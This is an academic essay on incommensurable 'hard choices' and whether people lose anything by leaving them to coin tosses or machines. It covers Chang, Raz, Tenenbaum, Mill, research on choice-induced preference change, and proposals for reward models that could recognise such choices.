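Chang also denies that a commitment is a kind of promise. A promise needs another person to accept it, and it works by triggering an existing reason to do whatever you promise. A commitment needs nobody else and creates the reason itself. She argues for the claim that commitments create reasons in three steps. First, committing can't be explained as believing, desiring or planning, because it involves willing something to be a reason. Second, anyone who wills this presupposes that it can succeed, just as someone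 who stipulates a word's meaning presupposes that the word can come to mean that. Third, it is implausible that people get reasons from some principle independent of the will when they do something that presupposes they can create reasons themselves. So if commitments change our reasons at all, they must do so by creating new ones.

The conclusion is conditional, and the second step doesn't remove the condition. Someone who casts a spell also presupposes that it can work. Stipulation works because the speaker and her readers go on to use the word in the new way, but it isn't obvious what plays this part when someone commits herself to intellectual excitement. Chang also argues that if all our reasons came from outside us, we would only discover what to do and never determine it. This will appeal to people who already think we determine it. Raz could reply that the will can determine what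 we do without creating reasons.

It is also odd that such a reason can disappear so easily. Chang says that a person can commit to building a life with George, until now a casual fling, and undo the commitment a moment later. Breaking it off may have bad consequences if they have married in the meantime, but those consequences come from the marriage. A reason that someone can cancel whenever it becomes inconvenient doesn't seem to guide her much.

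Tenenbaum raises a different problem, which is how anyone could deliberate about what to commit to. If given reasons favoured becoming a tax accountant over becoming a landscaper, the two careers wouldn't have been on a par. If created reasons favoured it, the person would already have had to create them, and the same question would arise about creating them. So the person appears to have no reason to commit to one career rather than the other. Chang has moved the unexplained step in Raz's account to an earlier point, and someone could ask why the person shouldn't flip a coin to choose what to commit to.

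### The objection that nothing is lost

Someone who has established that law and music are incommensurable for her could toss a coin. She would get a career that is no worse than the one she would have chosen, and she might save herself months of worry. She would have had no grounds for complaint if she had chosen law herself, so it's hard to see what grounds she has if the coin lands on law. A machine could do even better by first discarding the careers that are worse than others and then selecting at random from the rest.

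On a stronger version of the objection, incommensurability counts in favour of automation. People who distrust automated decisions usually fear that the machine will choose wrongly. Neither of two incommensurable options is the wrong choice, so these decisions look like some of the safest to hand over. Anyone who wants to keep them with people would do better to argue that one option is usually better after all, and that people are good at telling which.

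The objection is sound if all that matters about a choice is which option the person ends up with. Anyone who rejects it has to show that how she comes to have that option also matters.

### Is it wrong to toss a coin?

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that when a choice is hard because the options are on a par, it is "never intrinsically permissible to flip a coin". That is, the way the options relate to each other never makes a coin toss permissible, though there can be an extrinsic reason for one, such as saving time.

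This rests on Chang's view that each relation between options has its own fitting response. If one option is better, a rational person chooses it. If the options are equal, the person can pick. If they are incomparable, the person can only "plump", Chang's word for selecting one arbitrarily when reason gives no verdict. If they are on a par, the person should commit or drift. On this view, tossing a coin between law and philosophy mistakenly treats them as equal.

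This reply has several problems. That tossing a coin is fine for equal options doesn't show that it is wrong for all others, and Chang herself allows it when options are incomparable, when it is indeterminate which is better, or when the chooser is uncertain. So only someone who accepts parity can give this reply. It is also unclear why drifting is acceptable if tossing a coin isn't. A student who enters law school because it is the path of least resistance hasn't put her will behind anything about the law, and neither has a student who enters because a coin came up heads. Chang might say that only the second student treats the careers as interchangeable. But that student may know how different they are, and toss the coin because she can't face another month of thinking about the choice. Chang's claim doesn't rule out extrinsic reasons like this one, and most people who would like a machine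 to decide for them probably have a reason of that sort.

A piece from the Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities applies Chang's account to decisions about medical treatment, and suggests another reason not to leave them to chance. Such a decision may involve the relief of suffering, the commitment to supporting life and the rights of parents over their children's treatment. People acknowledge how special these values are by deliberating hard and making an active choice. This seems to explain why tossing a coin over a child's treatment would be shocking. But it supports serious deliberation more clearly than it supports giving the person who deliberates the final say, since parents could deliberate carefully and still let someone or something else decide.

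### Tenenbaum on why some choices call for deliberation

Tenenbaum argues that people are sometimes required to deliberate even when they know that neither option is better. He imagines Mary, an academic who has advised many colleagues on whether to retire early and has found each time that retiring and staying on were on a par. Now she faces the same choice, and she has no reason to think her case is unusual. She can therefore be practically certain, before thinking about it, that both options are permissible. Yet it would be bizarre for her to pick one without deliberating.

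He explains this with what he calls the Kantian condition, which says that acting rationally requires making the right choice for the right reasons. Whether a choice is justified therefore depends partly on why the person makes it. Suppose a menu offers asparagus soup, which is fairly tasty and fairly healthy; raw broccoli, which is healthier but not tasty; and a cheese soufflé, which is tastier but not healthy. Someone can sensibly order the soup because she wants a meal that is both tasty and healthy. If she orders it only because it is tasty, she has made a mistake, because the soufflé is tastier.

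Mary could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose she retires to live near her family in Minnesota and still has enough money. If she had read her emails from the administration, she would have known that the university's new rules let her work from there, so she could have had the same time with her family and a higher income. Retiring to write a novel might have been justified, because even under the new rules the job would have left her too little time for it. So when Mary knew that early retirement was permissible, she knew only that there was some good way of choosing it, and she still had to find one.

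Tenenbaum uses the same condition to explain a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Someone can save only one of two boxes from a fire. One holds a portrait of her grandmother, the other her son's graduation yearbook, and neither is more precious to her. If a $100 bill is attached to the box with the portrait, she may still save the yearbook. But if she can't remember which box is which, she should take the one with the money. She can give up $100 for the sake of the yearbook when she knows which box it is in, but otherwise either box gives her the same chance of saving it, so she would be giving up the money for nothing.

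This is a better reply to the objection than Chang's because it doesn't depend on parity or on created reasons. A coin toss could settle whether Mary retires, but it wouldn't give her a purpose in retiring, and she needs one to decide what to do once she has retired. Tenenbaum points out that people go on specifying their ends as they carry them out, so her purpose in retiring will guide how she spends her retirement.

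Unlike a coin, a machine could explain its recommendation. It could recommend that Mary retire to write a novel, and explain that none of her other options would leave enough time. Tenenbaum considers a similar case, in which Jeri lets a planner decide where to live, whom to marry and when to divorce. He thinks something is "seriously amiss" in such a life, even if the planner always chooses well. But the planner in his example explains very little. If it gave its reasons and Jeri came to act on them, Jeri might satisfy the Kantian condition while the planner still made the decisions. Tenenbaum admits that he has no conclusive argument for the condition. Even if we accept it, it shows that people need to understand their important choices, which isn't quite the same as showing that they need to settle them.

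### Sartre's student and a weekend away

Tossing a coin seems most clearly wrong in the case of Sartre's student, who must choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. In *Hard Choices* Chang notes that if the student leaves, his mother may lose another son to the war. His anguish seems to come from having strong reasons on both sides, and it would be hard to understand if, as Sartre thought, there were no reasons or values to guide the student before he chose.

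Someone deciding whether to spend a long weekend in Lisbon or Barcelona may find that neither is better and that a slightly cheaper flight to Lisbon doesn't settle it. Her choice then passes the same test for incommensurability. A friend who told her to toss a coin would be giving good advice, but it would be grotesque to tell the student to do the same.

Chang's account doesn't explain this contrast well. She says that choices of hairstyle and toaster oven can be hard choices too, because whether a choice is hard depends on how the options relate. So if Lisbon and Barcelona are on a par, tossing a coin between them is no more intrinsically permissible than it is for the student. The traveller's excuse must be something extrinsic, such as the weekend not being worth an evening's thought.

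Tenenbaum can say more, because what matters on this account is how much a choice leaves open. A weekend away involves few of the traveller's ends, and she can see most of what either city offers. The student's decision affects nearly everything he cares about, and either option could turn out in many ways. He might leave to fight and end up behind a desk, or stay for his mother's sake and come to resent her. How much a choice leaves open isn't quite the same as how much is at stake. The person in the fire values both the portrait and the yearbook greatly, but Tenenbaum thinks she doesn't need to deliberate between them, because it is clear what she would be saving each for.

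The student's case also supports the argument from self-formation less than it seems to. Part of what is wrong with tossing a coin may be that he owes his mother a better explanation than the result of a toss. He would owe her that even if the choice did nothing to form his character. Raz's two careers are a fairer test, because the person choosing may owe nobody an explanation. Intuitions about tossing a coin are weaker in that case. Some people would be appalled at the idea, while others might be relieved.

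### Elson's deflationary view

Elson doubts that we should draw any large conclusions from the way people agonise over these choices. He is responding to Chang, who argues that people often keep deliberating after they conclude that neither option is better, and that this seems rational. It would be a waste of time if they were only trying to find out which option is better, so perhaps they are creating reasons.

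Elson replies that it can be rational to keep deliberating even when one option is clearly better. He once found what seemed to be the best travel insurance for a trip to Texas, kept searching, and then bought the same policy. The extra search made him more confident and reassured him. He also imagines a prisoner who is certain that hitting a guard with a flowerpot is a better plan than locking him in the bathroom, but who can't act for an hour. It isn't irrational for the prisoner to spend that hour going over the plan. But someone choosing between a riper bunch of bananas and a bigger one may find them incommensurable, and would be foolish to think about it for long. Elson concludes that deliberation is worthwhile when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, whether or not the options are incommensurable.

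He adds that some of what looks like deliberation may be puzzlement. If someone had to find the shortest tall man in a crowded room, she would probably hesitate for a while among the borderline cases. She would end up picking one arbitrarily, and her hesitation wouldn't show that she had created a reason to pick him.

These examples seem to defeat the argument from continued deliberation. They are less effective against Tenenbaum, who agrees that people may go on deliberating and wants to explain why they sometimes must. He also observes that people double-checking an answer tend to turn to different questions, such as whether they miscalculated or relied on a bad source. Mary, by contrast, would go on thinking about her grandchild and her students, as she would if she had no idea how the options compared.

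If Elson is right, incommensurability by itself gives no reason to keep a decision with a person. But he doesn't claim that nothing is lost by tossing a coin instead, and choosing could still matter for some other reason on his view. He also allows that, if reasons depend on desires, people can change their own reasons in a more ordinary way. Someone who moves to the countryside for more space may come to like rural life or hate commuting, and her reasons will change as a result. But as with the clarinettist's years of rehearsal, the change comes from living with the decision, however she reached it.

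## How choosing forms a person's tastes and character

Living in the countryside might change a person's tastes no matter who picked the house. If so, anyone defending premise 3, that people form their tastes and characters by settling hard choices, has to explain what making the choice adds.

### Expression, change and constitution

Suppose Raz's clarinettist has just chosen music over law. Her choice may express a character she already had, because she always cared a little more about music than about money. It may change her character, so that she cares more about music afterwards because she chose it. Or it may partly constitute what she stands for, as when Kozlovski's musician puts artistic pleasure ahead of security by choosing music. Making that choice is itself taking a stand, rather than a cause of taking one, just as signing a contract is itself becoming a party to it.

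If choices only express character, premise 3 is false. A machine that knew the clarinettist well enough could detect that she leans towards music and act on it. She would lose a chance to show who she is, but her character would be the same.

Experiments can test the claim that choices cause changes in character. The claim that choices constitute character is harder to test. It would make premise 5 easy to defend, because a machine that chose music for her would not mean that she had put music first. But it depends on the idea of commitment that Elson and Tenenbaum question, and it implies little about her tastes, since she could stand for artistic pleasure and still find most rehearsals dull.

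### Mill on exercising the faculties

John Stuart Mill argues in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) that choosing develops a person's character. He claims that perception, judgment, moral preference and other human faculties "are exercised only in making a choice", and that someone who follows custom makes no choice. Like muscles, he says, these faculties improve only with use. In his view, a person who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate, while one who chooses his own has to observe, foresee consequences, gather material for the decision, discriminate between the options, and then have the firmness to stick to what he decided.

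Mill grants that such a person might follow a good path and avoid harm, but asks what he would be worth as a human being. He also imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and try legal cases, and thinks that replacing even the imperfect people of his day with them would be a considerable loss. His argument, like premise 5, doesn't depend on the machines doing a bad job.

Mill's word "only" seems too strong. A detective uses perception and judgment to work out who committed a crime, and so does someone checking a machine's recommendation for mistakes. Mill's argument also isn't specific to incommensurable choices. Choosing the better of two surgeons takes observation and foresight, and may train them more effectively than an incommensurable choice does, because people can sometimes discover that they chose the worse surgeon. The clarinettist can't discover that law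 was the better career if neither career was better. Mill gives people a reason to stay in practice at making decisions, but they could get much of that practice from decisions that have right answers.

### Raz on being part author of one's life

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz describes the autonomous person as part author of his own life. Autonomy requires mental abilities such as planning, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation. Floyd explains that Raz derives from this ideal people's duties to tolerate one another's ways of life, help one another develop the inner capacities for autonomy, and ensure that everyone has an adequate range of options.

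Raz illustrates the need for adequate options with two people he thinks aren't autonomous. A man trapped in a pit has enough food to live on, but his only choices are trivial ones, such as when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly, so all her decisions are about staying alive.

A person whose machines made every important decision would resemble the man in the pit in having only trivial choices left, such as what to eat for lunch. This gives some support for restricting premise 1 to important decisions. But unlike the man in the pit, he could start making the important decisions himself, so he might meet all of Raz's conditions for autonomy. Raz can still criticise his life, because Raz distinguishes having the conditions for autonomy from living autonomously, and contrasts an autonomous life with drifting through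 life without ever using one's capacity to choose.

Raz describes the autonomous person as only part author of his life. He rejects the idea of a person who creates himself from nothing, with no fixed biological or social nature. He also thinks, as Floyd explains, that people can pursue most valuable activities only where a social practice supports them. Nobody could become an orchestral clarinettist in a society without orchestras. So Raz's ideal requires that people have a share in making their lives, but it doesn't specify how large the share must be or require it to include any particular decision.

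### Autonomy as endorsement

Premise 4, that autonomy includes forming one's tastes and character for oneself, conflicts with a well-known view that Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed from the 1970s. They distinguished people's desires from their attitudes to those desires. For example, an addict may want a drug and also want to be rid of that desire. On this view, roughly, people are autonomous when they act on desires they endorse on reflection, however those desires arose.

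Suppose a lottery had placed the clarinettist in the orchestra. Ten years later she cares about phrasing and, on reflection, is glad she does. On the endorsement view, she is as autonomous as a colleague who chose music, and premise 4 is false.

The usual objection is that someone could manipulate a person into endorsing anything. A hypnotist might implant both a desire to serve him and a wish to keep that desire. Many philosophers therefore add a condition about where desires come from. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes widespread agreement that autonomy requires authenticity as well as competence, and that values are not authentic if they result from distortion or illegitimate outside influence.

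This extra condition handles the hypnotist case, but it isn't enough to defend premise 4. The lottery involved no manipulation, and rehearsals shaped the clarinettist much as they shaped everyone else in the orchestra. Premise 4 requires a history that is free of manipulation and also includes her own choices.

A better argument for the premise is that endorsement may come too late. If she becomes a clarinettist, she may be glad to care about music, and if she becomes a lawyer, she may be just as glad to care about the law. Her endorsement would then support both lives equally and give her no say in which one she gets. Raz's ideal does give her a say. Someone who holds the endorsement view can reply that she doesn't need one, as long as she can later reject a life she dislikes. The two sides disagree about whether having a say is valuable in itself, and experiments can't settle this.

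### Whether choices change preferences

Experiments can test the claim that choices change people. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice design, in which participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated similarly, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance attributes this to people's discomfort at having given up something good, which they reduce by revising their opinions of the options. Daryl Bem proposed instead that people infer what they like from what they see themselves choose.

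For about fifty years psychologists treated the spread as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that it would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are noisy, so someone might give two pictures 7 out of 10 even though her true liking is 7.5 for one and 6.5 for the other. If she has to choose, she will probably take the picture she likes more. When she rates them again, the ratings will on average be 7.5 and 6.5, so the chosen picture gains half a point and the other loses half a point, although her liking for them has not changed.

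Chen and Risen proved that this happens whenever ratings and choices both partly reflect preferences and ratings measure them imperfectly. Researchers using the free-choice design can therefore mistake the expression of a preference for a change in it. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated 10,000 experiments with participants whose preferences never changed. The simulations reproduced the spread, and it was larger after difficult choices than after easy ones, a pattern psychologists had taken as support for dissonance theory.

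To measure the problem, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it. In the group that chose first, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. In the other group they moved apart by 1.75 places, even though these students hadn't yet made the choice. The difference was not statistically significant. A second study, with 100 students, made the choice matter more by telling them they would definitely receive the print they chose. The averages were 1.94 and 0.94, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

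Researchers have since used designs that avoid the artefact or subtract it. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that publication bias explained it. Izuma and Murayama had earlier found an effect of 0.26 from only four studies, compared with 0.61 in a previous meta-analysis of the free-choice design.

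Choosing seems to change preferences, though less than psychologists once thought. If two groups had normally distributed scores with means 0.40 standard deviations apart, a random member of the higher group would outscore a random member of the lower one about 61 per cent of the time.

### A person's choice and a computer's

The argument is about who chooses, but most of this research compares choosing with not choosing. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) tested this more directly in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*. Participants rated 80 holiday destinations by how happy they would be to go there. The researchers then told them that the names of two destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to press a button for the one they preferred. Only nonsense symbols actually flashed up. Two destinations then appeared, with a star above the one on the side the participant had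 selected. Existing preferences couldn't have guided these choices, so the artefact couldn't arise.

Among 21 participants, ratings of the "chosen" destinations rose by a small fraction of a point on a six-point scale, and ratings of the rejected ones didn't change. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 participants, a computer selected the destinations at random and participants pressed a button to show which it had selected. Their ratings didn't change significantly.

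This is rather weak evidence for premise 5. The samples were small, and Izuma and Murayama point out that the effect is significant only on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than the usual kind. Also, the participants in the first experiment hadn't chosen a destination, but only believed they had. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes a related trick, in which experimenters secretly swapped the jam that people had picked in a taste test, and the people then justified a choice they hadn't made. If believing they chose is enough to change people's tastes, a machine could produce the same change by making them think the decision was theirs.

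The computer in these experiments also chose at random, without knowing what anyone liked. If Bem is right that people learn their preferences by observing their choices, a random selection would teach them nothing about themselves. A program that said it had studied someone's tastes and settled on Greece might be more persuasive, and that person's liking for Greece might then rise as it would if they had chosen it themselves. The results also do not clearly favour choosing over tossing a coin. Sharot and colleagues suggest that people who flip a coin to make a life-altering decision probably become more committed to the result.

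Sharot, Fleming and colleagues later tested how long the change lasts, in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (2012). Nineteen students chose between holiday destinations they could see, while a computer chose for another 20. When students chose between destinations they had rated equally, they rated the ones they picked higher straight afterwards (effect size 1.64). The increase was still there two and a half to three years later (effect size 1.34), but the researchers could retest only nine people in each group. The computer's choices had no effect on ratings at either time.

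These effect sizes aren't comparable with the 0.40 from the meta-analysis, because they include the artefact. To estimate the artefact, the researchers asked nine students from the computer group to choose for themselves three years later. These students' ratings of the destinations they then picked had already risen straight after the computer's choices. The rise was smaller than in the group that chose first, which suggests that choosing had some effect of its own. But Izuma and Murayama object that a choice made after three years may be noisier than one made on the day, and that the paper reports no significant difference between the groups at the later test. The lack of an effect from the computer's choices isn't fully independent evidence, since the paper reuses some of the earlier experiment's data.

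### From holiday ratings to character

Nobody in these experiments went on the holidays, so the findings concern how people imagine options they haven't tried. The few results about jobs are less encouraging for premise 3. Sharot and colleagues cite a follow-up of business school graduates by Victor Vroom and Edward Deci, in which people's inflated view of the job they chose shrank once they had experienced it, although the rejected job stayed devalued. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a paper on preferences for smells, cites an experiment by Walster in which ratings of a chosen job fell after four minutes, rose after fifteen, and returned to their starting level after ninety.

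Even a lasting change in how someone rates Greece falls far short of a change in character. Character includes what a person notices, tolerates, and treats as a reason across many situations. If choosing Greece over Thailand also made her like other places with ancient ruins, or spend more of her free time on history, that would be closer to what premise 3 claims. The holiday experiments measured only how people rated the destinations.

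The pairs may not have been incommensurable either. Someone who rates two holidays 4 out of 6 may like them equally, or may slightly prefer one but be unable to show it on such a coarse scale. If the effect also occurs with ties, it isn't a reason for people to keep hard choices in particular, because trivial choices, such as between two tins of beans, would have the same effect.

This evidence is also in tension with premise 4. If Festinger is right, people's preferences change to make them feel better about what they did, usually without their noticing. Buijsman and colleagues treat unconscious shifts in values as a threat to autonomy when AI systems cause them. It would be odd to count the same kind of shift as self-formation when a person's own choice causes it. Someone could reply that the person's choice is at least her own, whereas the system's influence comes from outside. But on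 Raz's ideal, people shape their lives by acting on reasons, and adjusting one's preferences afterwards to feel better about a choice is a poor example of that.

### Living with what one did not choose

People also form their characters by living with things they never chose. A child doesn't choose her parents or her first language. A man who has to care for a sick brother may become more patient than he would have in any career he might have chosen. If unchosen circumstances shape character so thoroughly, adding another, such as a career assigned by a machine, may seem to do little harm.

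One reply is that people still make choices within circumstances they didn't choose. The brother may become patient because he chooses each day not to lose his temper. This is plausible, but it also supports the other side, because someone whom a machine had placed in an orchestra would still decide how hard to practise and whether to stay. She would lose only the choice to join, and would keep most of the everyday choices that form her character.

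A better reply is that choosing affects how people live with the result. *The effects of choice on intrinsic motivation and related outcomes* (2008), a meta-analysis of 41 studies, found that giving people a choice increased their motivation, effort and sense of competence. A clarinettist who chose music might therefore practise harder, and her ten years in rehearsal might change her more. However, the effect on motivation was stronger when the choice was unrelated to what people were learning. If that holds for careers, choosing how to decorate her practice room might motivate her more than choosing her profession.

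To find out how much choosing a career adds to the effect of working in it, researchers might compare musicians who chose the profession with musicians who were assigned to it. But people who choose music probably cared more about it to begin with, which is Chen and Risen's problem on a larger scale. A better study would take people torn between two careers, let half of them choose, assign the rest to one of the two at random, and follow both groups for years, but few people would agree to take part.

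Even if the two groups turned out alike, defenders of premise 4 could say that only one group had taken part in making their own lives. They might add that most people would object to parents who assigned their daughter a career, even if it turned out well. But part of that objection is surely that the parents subjected her to their will, which Raz's independence condition also forbids. Since a lottery has no will, the example supports the case against automation less than it seems to.

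So the objection doesn't refute premise 4, because a person can be part author of a life that contains much she didn't choose. But it does weaken premise 5. Someone who lets a machine choose her career has less of a part in forming herself, and how much less depends on what she decides later.

### One decision or many

It may also seem that handing over a single decision rarely matters. If choosing is like exercise, as Mill thought, skipping it once does no harm, and people lose something only if they hand over their decisions habitually.

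The evidence on skills fits this. Buijsman and colleagues report that auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software were less able to perform audit tasks than similarly experienced auditors who hadn't. In another study, students who had used an AI tool to write peer reviews wrote shorter and more generic comments once the researchers took it away. That study compared the students' unaided work with their aided work, so it shows dependence on the tool more clearly than a loss of skill.

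Auditing also has right and wrong answers. Neither of two incommensurable careers is a mistake, so it is less clear what getting worse at choosing between them would mean. Tenenbaum's work suggests that it could mean choosing for worse reasons. Someone out of practice might pick a permissible career for the sake of something another career offered more of, like the diner who orders the soup only because it is tasty when another dish is tastier. Researchers could test for this, but the studies of auditors and students don't.

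How far the objection succeeds depends on what choosing is supposed to do. If choosing trains a person's faculties, the objection is right, because people need to make enough decisions, but no particular decision is essential. If a person's choices make up what they stand for, a single decision can matter a great deal, because someone who has never had to choose between art and security may never have taken a stand on which matters more. Raz's ideal of being part author of one's life falls somewhere in between. A person could leave one part of their life to chance and still meet that ideal, but a career makes up more of a life than a holiday does.

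A further risk of handing over decisions one at a time is that, if no single decision makes a noticeable difference, a person may have a good reason to hand over each one and still end up making hardly any herself. Judging each case separately isn't enough to avoid this. She also needs some idea of how many important decisions to keep, and neither Mill nor Raz specifies a number.

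## Whether a machine can recognise and settle such choices

A machine that could tell hard decisions from easy ones would be useful to someone who wanted to hand over only the easy ones. Goodman and Wang both think that current systems can't do this because of how engineers build them. They also think that a machine facing a hard choice can do no better than pick an option. These are partly claims about technology, so new technology could make them false.

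### Goodman's argument from objective functions

Engineers train most machine-learning systems by adjusting them to improve a number, which is calculated by a formula called an objective function. In supervised learning, the number measures how far the system's predictions are from the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it is a reward the system earns for its actions. Goodman quotes computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which is roughly that having a goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward.

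Goodman argues that hard choices refute this hypothesis, because no pair of scores can represent two careers that are on a par. He concludes that AI can't resolve hard choices, however powerful it becomes. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has described the company's goal as solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else", but in Goodman's view that could not include hard choices.

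The argument works against a system whose objective function scores the options themselves, such as a career app that gives law 71 points and music 68. But in training, the objective function often scores something else, such as the program's mistakes. Suppose engineers train a program on thousands of pairs of careers, each labelled with the verdict of thoughtful people, and one possible verdict is that neither career is better and they aren't equal. The objective function counts the program's mistakes as a single number, but the program can still output the verdict that a pair has no ranking. So the need for a single number in training doesn't by itself stop a machine from recognising hard choices.

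Goodman is more convincing about machines that learn what people value by watching them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building machines that start out uncertain about human values and infer them from people's choices. But as with the shopper who bought apples and oranges, a choice needn't reveal a preference. Wang adds that someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona may have come to prefer it only by deliberating, in which case there was no preference for a machine to discover beforehand.

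Goodman claims that people often have no preference until they choose. As evidence, he cites research in which people's choices between two things conflicted with the prices they put on them. He calls such inconsistency "a mark of agency". This seems too generous, since someone who prices a concert ticket above a restaurant voucher and then chooses the voucher may just have been careless. The research shows that preferences can be unsettled, but they could be unsettled even when one option is better.

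### Scalarised and Pareto optimisation

In the 2026 revision of his paper, Wang separates two problems that Goodman treats together. The identification problem is to distinguish hard choices from ties and from choices where one option is better. The resolution problem is to settle a hard choice by deliberating, as people often do. A machine could solve only the first, for example if it recognised that a choice was hard and then selected an option at random.

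Wang thinks the identification problem comes from the two standard methods for pursuing several objectives at once. The first, scalarised optimisation, combines the objectives into one weighted score and takes the option with the highest. Suppose an app rates careers out of ten, first for financial security and then for artistic satisfaction. Law gets (8, 4) and music gets (5, 7). If *w* is the weight on security, a career's overall score is:

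*w* × security + (1 − *w*) × artistic satisfaction

With a weight of 0.5, law and music both score 6, so the app reports a tie. With any other weight, it reports that one is better. No weight would make it report that they are incommensurable. The tie also fails the small-improvement test. If law improves slightly to (8.2, 4.2), its score rises to 6.2 and the app recommends it, although the improvement may be far too small to decide the choice for the person.

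The second method, Pareto optimisation, doesn't use weights. It discards an option only if some other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It would discard a third career rated (4, 3), because law is better on both objectives. It would keep both law and music, because each is better than the other on one objective.

Options that survive Pareto optimisation may still be commensurable. Two options can survive even when one is clearly better, as in Wang's example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If eating cake is one of the objectives, neither option eliminates the other, yet nobody would find the choice hard. Equally good options can survive too. A shopper might like three apples and four oranges exactly as much as one apple and seven oranges. Each bundle contains more of one fruit, so Pareto optimisation keeps both,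 just as it would if she found them incommensurable.

Pareto optimisation therefore identifies options that involve a trade-off, but it doesn't show whether the trade-off is hard or select an option. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that a system can then only apply a hidden weighting, select arbitrarily, or ask a person. He thinks that a system which selects arbitrarily can no longer be said to follow human values. That doesn't follow if the remaining options are all permissible, because an arbitrary selection between them needn't go against anything people value. Spizzirri would need a further argument, such as Chang's or Tenenbaum's, that selecting arbitrarily is itself a mistake.

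### Reward models that must agree

Wang suggests a way for a machine to identify hard choices, based on the idea that options are incommensurable when people may rank them in more than one way. Engineers would build several reward models, each scoring the options with slightly different weights. The machine would prefer an option only if every model scored it highest. Machine-learning engineers often combine several models, but they usually take a vote among the models or average their results, which would hide the disagreement that Wang wants to detect.

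Suppose any weight on security from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible. The table gives each career's overall score at weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Career (security, artistic satisfaction) | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music (5, 7) | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Law (8, 4) | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Slightly better law (8.2, 4.2) | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Much better law (9, 5) | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.4 |

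Music beats law at a weight of 0.4 but loses to it at 0.6, so the reward models rank the two careers differently and the machine reports a hard choice. The slightly better legal career beats the ordinary one at every weight, but the models still differ on whether it beats music, so the machine's results follow the pattern of the small-improvement argument. The much better legal career beats music at every permissible weight, and the machine ranks it above music. Pareto optimisation still can't rank those two, because music remains ahead on artistic satisfaction.

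The example also helps with a difficulty that Laitinen and Sahlgren raise in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, which is that parity isn't transitive. Law can be on a par with music, and music with a slightly better legal career, although the two legal careers are not on a par with each other. They infer that a machine would have to learn parity from data about pairs of options, which would make the dataset hugely complex. They also think that rival theories, which do without parity, would be easier to build into robots. But the reward models in the example reproduce the pattern from just two ratings for each career. The rival theories also face the same difficulty if a machine is to recognise hard choices, because the relation "neither option is better and they aren't equal" isn't transitive on any theory.

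A more serious problem is that the range of weights would come from people, so the machine would recognise hard choices only as well as people had described them to it. If the permissible weights ran only from 0.45 to 0.55, raising both of law's ratings by just over 0.3 would make it the better career. With the wider range, it takes more than 0.6. Engineers could ask people which weights seem reasonable, but few people have a view on whether security should count for at least 40 per cent. Any exact limit also looks arbitrary, since it is hard to see why 0.4 would be permissible and 0.39 a mistake.

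The ratings can also be wrong. Laitinen and Sahlgren give several examples in which value doesn't increase in proportion to the quantity measured. A tenth car adds much less to someone's life than the first, and a machine with one part missing may be worthless. A program that calculated financial security directly from salary would therefore make mistakes even if its weights were right. They stress that programmers would face this problem even if no options were incommensurable.

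It is also hard to say what disagreement between reward models means. Wang rejects a simpler proposal to treat a choice as hard whenever a machine's probabilities are spread evenly over the options. Engineers measure this spread as entropy, which is 1 bit when a machine gives two options probabilities of 50 and 50 per cent, and about 0.47 bits when it gives them 10 and 90 per cent. Wang objects that the probabilities could be even because the options are equal or because the machine lacks information.

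Wang's own method avoids confusing hard choices with ties. In the career example, the reward models all score two careers equally only if the careers match in both security and artistic satisfaction. But it is less clear that the method separates incommensurability from ignorance. An epistemicist could build the same reward models while believing that one weight between 0.4 and 0.6 is correct and that nobody knows which. Wang says that his method differs from "robust optimisation", a technique for handling uncertain weights, because it assumes that no correct weight exists. But the machine would classify the same choices as hard whichever of these the designers believed.

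Even so, the method seems to solve the identification problem well enough for many purposes. Engineers might not need to know whether epistemicism is true to build a machine that detects when reasonable weightings conflict. Wang presents the method as a conceptual exploration and hasn't tested it. He expects it to be slower and more expensive than using a single reward model.

### Whether a machine needs to recognise hard choices

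For decades, people have used computer programs to make decisions without requiring them to recognise incommensurability. Wang accepts that it would be a double standard to object to AI merely because it can't do this either. But he thinks the problem becomes more pressing when systems have more general tasks and people supervise them less closely.

He calls one of his reasons the blockage problem. Suppose all experts on ethics agreed about which values matter, and agreed that no exact weighting of them is correct. Engineers who wanted a machine to follow the experts' values would then have no correct weights to enter. If they entered 50 per cent for efficiency and 50 per cent for fairness, the machine would treat some choices as settled even though the experts agreed they were hard. More research into the experts' beliefs wouldn't help, because the engineers would already know them.

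Wang also thinks we would distrust a machine that never found a choice hard. If Sartre's student had decided between his mother and the war without any difficulty, we might think something was wrong with him. This argument is less persuasive when applied to machines. We would distrust the student because his ease suggests that he doesn't love his mother, but we don't expect a machine such as a route planner to love anyone. Patients would have good reason to distrust a system, though, if doctors regarded two treatments as incommensurable and the system presented one as simply better, because it would be misleading them.

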